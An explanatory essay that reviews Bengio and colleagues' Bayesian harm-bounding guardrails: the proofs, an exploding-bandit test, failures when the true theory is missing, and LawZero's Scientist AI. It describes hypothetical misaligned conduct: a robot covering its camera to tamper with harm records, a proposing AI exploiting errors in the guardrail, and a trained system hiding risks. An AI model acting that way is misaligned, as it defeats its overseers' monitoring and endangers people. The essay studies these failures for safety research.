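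For each action, the guardrail multiplies every theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. It finds the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the true risk.

The proof takes two steps. Let w and h be the posterior and the probability of harm for the selected theory, and w\* and h\* the same for the true theory. The selected theory has the highest product, so wh ≥ w\*h\*. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, w\* ≥ w, and therefore

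w\*h ≥ wh ≥ w\*h\*

Dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*.

Before that point the estimate can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 10% and implies a 30% risk, while a rival has a posterior of 80% and implies a 5% risk. The products of posterior and risk are 0.03 and 0.04, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate of 5%. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, which depends on how much the theories' predictions of the data differ. If a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a 60% chance, 100 tosses typically multiply the odds in favour of the true theory by about 7.7.

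### Data that change as the AI acts

An AI's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent draws from a fixed source. The other bound drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk of harm ≤ highest risk under any theory the guardrail keeps

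at every step and for every possible action, provided that

α < δ × prior of the true theory

To prove this, Bengio and colleagues track the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. It can rise when the data are misleading, but it does not rise on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory says it lands heads 80% of the time, and both theories start at 50%, so the reciprocal starts at 2. After heads, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.5/1.3 and the reciprocal rises to 2.6. After tails, the posterior rises to 0.5/0.7 and the reciprocal falls to 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

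Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, implies that if such a number is never negative and does not rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare the number to a share price. If a share had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its current price, an investor could buy it, sell if it reached that level, and make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average.

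With k = 1/δ, the posterior of the true theory therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the highest risk among the theories kept is at least the true risk. The bound δ on the chance of error covers all steps together, so it doesn't grow with the number of times an AI consults the guardrail.

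The developer has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and so has to assume a minimum for the true theory's prior. This is easy with a uniform prior over a short list. With 1,024 theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

A weaker version of the bound avoids α. It takes the highest product of posterior and risk, as in the fixed-source case, and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. With the same figures, this multiplies the product by 20,480. If the leading theory has a posterior of 90% and the risk under it is one in a thousand, the bound is above 18, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

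### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms, like those of slot machines. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden reward vector marks which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by considering all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible reward vectors equally likely.

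If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best arm, so pulling an arm with exactly that average causes an explosion half the time. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which is meant to represent conflicts between profit and safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The table shows the results over 10,000 games.

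| Guardrail | Estimate of an arm's risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Risk under the true reward vector | Almost no explosions with a strict limit on risk |
| Averaging | Average over all vectors, weighted by posterior | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with a looser limit, and usually less reward than cheating |
| Fixed-source bound | Risk under the vector with the highest product of posterior and risk | Very cautious, although the game breaks its assumptions |
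| Changing-data bound | Highest risk under any vector kept | Blocks almost everything when α is near 0 and almost nothing when α is near 1 |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per step. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would explode with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%.

A rough calculation shows why a small α blocks so much. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. At the first step all 1,024 vectors are equally likely, so a guardrail with α below 0.00005 keeps all of them, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that vector, any arm with three or more features has more than a 10% chance of exploding. With a 10% limit, about 57% of games would end before the agent made any choice.

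A large α causes the opposite problem. If α is 0.1, the guardrail keeps only ten of the 1,024 equally likely vectors at the first step, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. For arms that would really explode half the time, Bengio and colleagues found that a large α usually made the estimate too low. Across all arms, the estimate was too high much more often than the theorem guarantees, but only because it was too high for the safer arms.

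For this game, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is zero or less once α reaches about 0.001. Values of α small enough to give a strong guarantee stop the agent from doing much, and it can play only at values where the theorem guarantees nothing. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment thus supports the theorem but gives little evidence that the guardrail is useful.

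### Theories that predict the same data

Like partial identification, the guardrail considers many models and uses the worst. Partial identification keeps every model that agrees with the data and the assumptions, whereas the guardrail also drops models whose posterior is too low. This difference matters when two theories predict exactly the same data, because no observation can change their relative weights from those the prior gave them.

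In the half-and-half product experiment, the "no effect" and "full swap" populations produce the same data. Suppose an analyst considers only these two and gives "full swap" a prior of one in a million. After a billion users, its posterior is still one in a million. If α is 0.0001, the guardrail drops "full swap" and estimates that the change harms nobody. If α is below one in a million, the guardrail keeps both populations and estimates that the change could harm half of users, the upper end of the identified set.

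The theorem still holds here. The prior on "full swap" is one in a million, so if "full swap" is true, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α below one in 20 million. An analyst who is wrongly confident that "full swap" can be ignored will choose a larger α, and no amount of data will reveal the mistake. Partial identification gives 0.5 without using a probability for either population.

The guardrail also needs a countable list of theories. In the product experiment, the fraction harmed could be any number from 0 to 0.5. A prior spread evenly over that range gives each exact number a probability of zero, so an analyst would have to use a grid of values instead.

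### Harm and recorded harm

Bengio and colleagues discuss a pair of theories that is more worrying for AI safety. In one, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it is 1 when harm has been recorded. The theories are otherwise identical, so they make the same predictions as long as the recording works.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns about injuries from a camera, and its prior assigns 99.9% to "recorded harm" and 0.1% to "actual harm". Years of accurate recordings leave these probabilities unchanged. If α is 0.01, the guardrail drops "actual harm" and then evaluates covering the camera as a very effective way to prevent injuries.

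Data gathered after the robot covers the camera would make the problem worse. If someone is hurt and the camera records nothing, the observation fits the "recorded harm" theory and counts against the "actual harm" theory. The guarantee also no longer applies, because the theory that correctly describes harm no longer describes how the data are produced.

Bengio and colleagues therefore concentrate on preventing the first act of tampering. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories for as long as the recording works. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail can block the robot from covering the camera. This is a sensible use of the worst case, because the guardrail doesn't have to identify the true theory. But the developer still has to put the right theory on the list, include tampering in its definition of harm and give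 it enough prior weight.

### When the true theory is not on the list

Both bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list. To be sure of this, a developer would have to check that some theory on the list describes the world correctly wherever harm is possible, which amounts to checking the world model. There is no short proof that the list is complete, as there was for the four kinds of user in the product experiment.

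Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what happens when the condition fails. Suppose the coin is fair, but only two theories have any prior weight, one putting the probability of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% theory by 4, and each extra tail divides them by 4. Over time, almost all the posterior weight moves to one wrong theory, then to the other, and it keeps switching.

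If heads means harm, this also breaks the guardrail. Suppose each theory has a prior of 50%, δ is 0.05 and α is 0.024, as the theorem would require if either theory were true. Whenever tails lead heads by three, the posterior of the 80% theory is 1/65, or 1.5%, so the guardrail drops it. It then estimates the risk at 20% when the true risk is 50%. With a fair coin, this will keep happening however long the tossing continues.

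Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. This does not help in the coin example, where both theories are equally close. More generally, a theory can predict most observations well and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

Another answer is to consider more theories. Bengio's blog post on the paper, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, states the condition as "a sufficiently broad prior". Adding theories makes the list more likely to include the truth, but leaves less prior probability for each theory, so α has to shrink. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, a theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α must be below 4 × 10⁻³² for δ = 0.05. Any realistic theory of how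 people respond to an AI would need far more than 100 bits.

The tiny cut-off is less of a problem when data can distinguish the theories. Suppose a rival starts out as probable as the true theory and differs from it as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time differs from a fair one. The rival would typically fall below the cut-off after about 3,500 tosses. The small α causes lasting excess caution when a theory predicts serious harm from actions the AI has never tried and otherwise agrees with the truth. The guardrail would keep blocking those actions, which would prevent the AI from collecting the data that could refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but they leave open how much this would reduce the excess caution.

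They also hope for bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about how a risky decision could go wrong, so that no single theory has to be right about everything. Infra-Bayesianism already uses partial hypotheses, and the forum post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents it as a response to the problem of realizability.

Practical problems remain even if the true theory is on the list. An exact posterior is feasible for 1,024 reward vectors but not for theories of the world, so a neural network would have to approximate it. A separate search would have to find the most cautious plausible theory before each action. The theorem does not cover errors in the risk estimate, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

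A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, acknowledges that the harm estimates probably also depend on solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows instead of what people would say. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs". This is fair because the proofs connect a list of theories to a limit on risk, and someone has to defend the list by other means.

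### LawZero's later work

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing an AI called the Scientist AI to make such estimates. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The Scientist AI would estimate whether a less trusted AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument for the proposed system's safety. The system learns from statements that are either true or false. Its designers would rewrite most training text as a record of who said what, so that "the drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer said in 2025 that the drug is safe". The claim that the drug is safe becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the system has to estimate its probability.

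This addresses the problem of recorded harm by separating "someone reported an injury" from "someone was injured". But most of the data are still reports. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect the system to learn the intended meaning of "injured" because one fact about the world can explain many reports more compactly than a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test. It relies on the prior favouring compact explanations, so it could fail if a theory of what people report is simpler than a theory of what happened.

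The new guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it withholds the answer. It measures the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, an answer could raise the risk from 1% to almost 2%, or from 50% to almost 67%. The baseline is silence, and the paper acknowledges that a developer would need a separate analysis where silence is itself dangerous.

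The new guardrail differs from the earlier proposal by using the system's overall posterior probability of harm, which averages across theories, instead of the highest risk under any plausible theory. This makes it similar to the averaging guardrail in the bandit game. In the committee example, it would estimate a 5.9% risk even if the member who said 50% was right. A strict limit would help, but the theorem about the most cautious plausible theory doesn't apply to this guardrail.

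The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, which is that training might produce a system that hides risks. It groups possible systems by how well they score on the training objective, and gives the bound

probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world. They admit that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Tests could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but they could not certify a low value on their own.

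They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the illustration is too reassuring, because all 10,000 errors could come from a single misunderstanding of what harms people. If 1% of systems had a misunderstanding that caused all the errors, the probability of all 10,000 would be 1%.

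Realizability is still a requirement. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend it by noting that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This is a good reason to think the true theory could be on the list, but it doesn't show that the theory has enough weight to affect the estimate.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior instead of the truth. If a hazard doesn't show up in the data, a system that matches the posterior perfectly counts as safe but can still cause harm. Even when danger is measured this way, someone has to check or assume that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, together they could raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%. The paper suggests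 dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leaves the details to future work.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that announced the paper, says the argument is not an absolute guarantee and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems built around the predictor. The paper contains no experiments. In late July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA that it called essential to training and evaluating core parts of the Scientist AI at scale.
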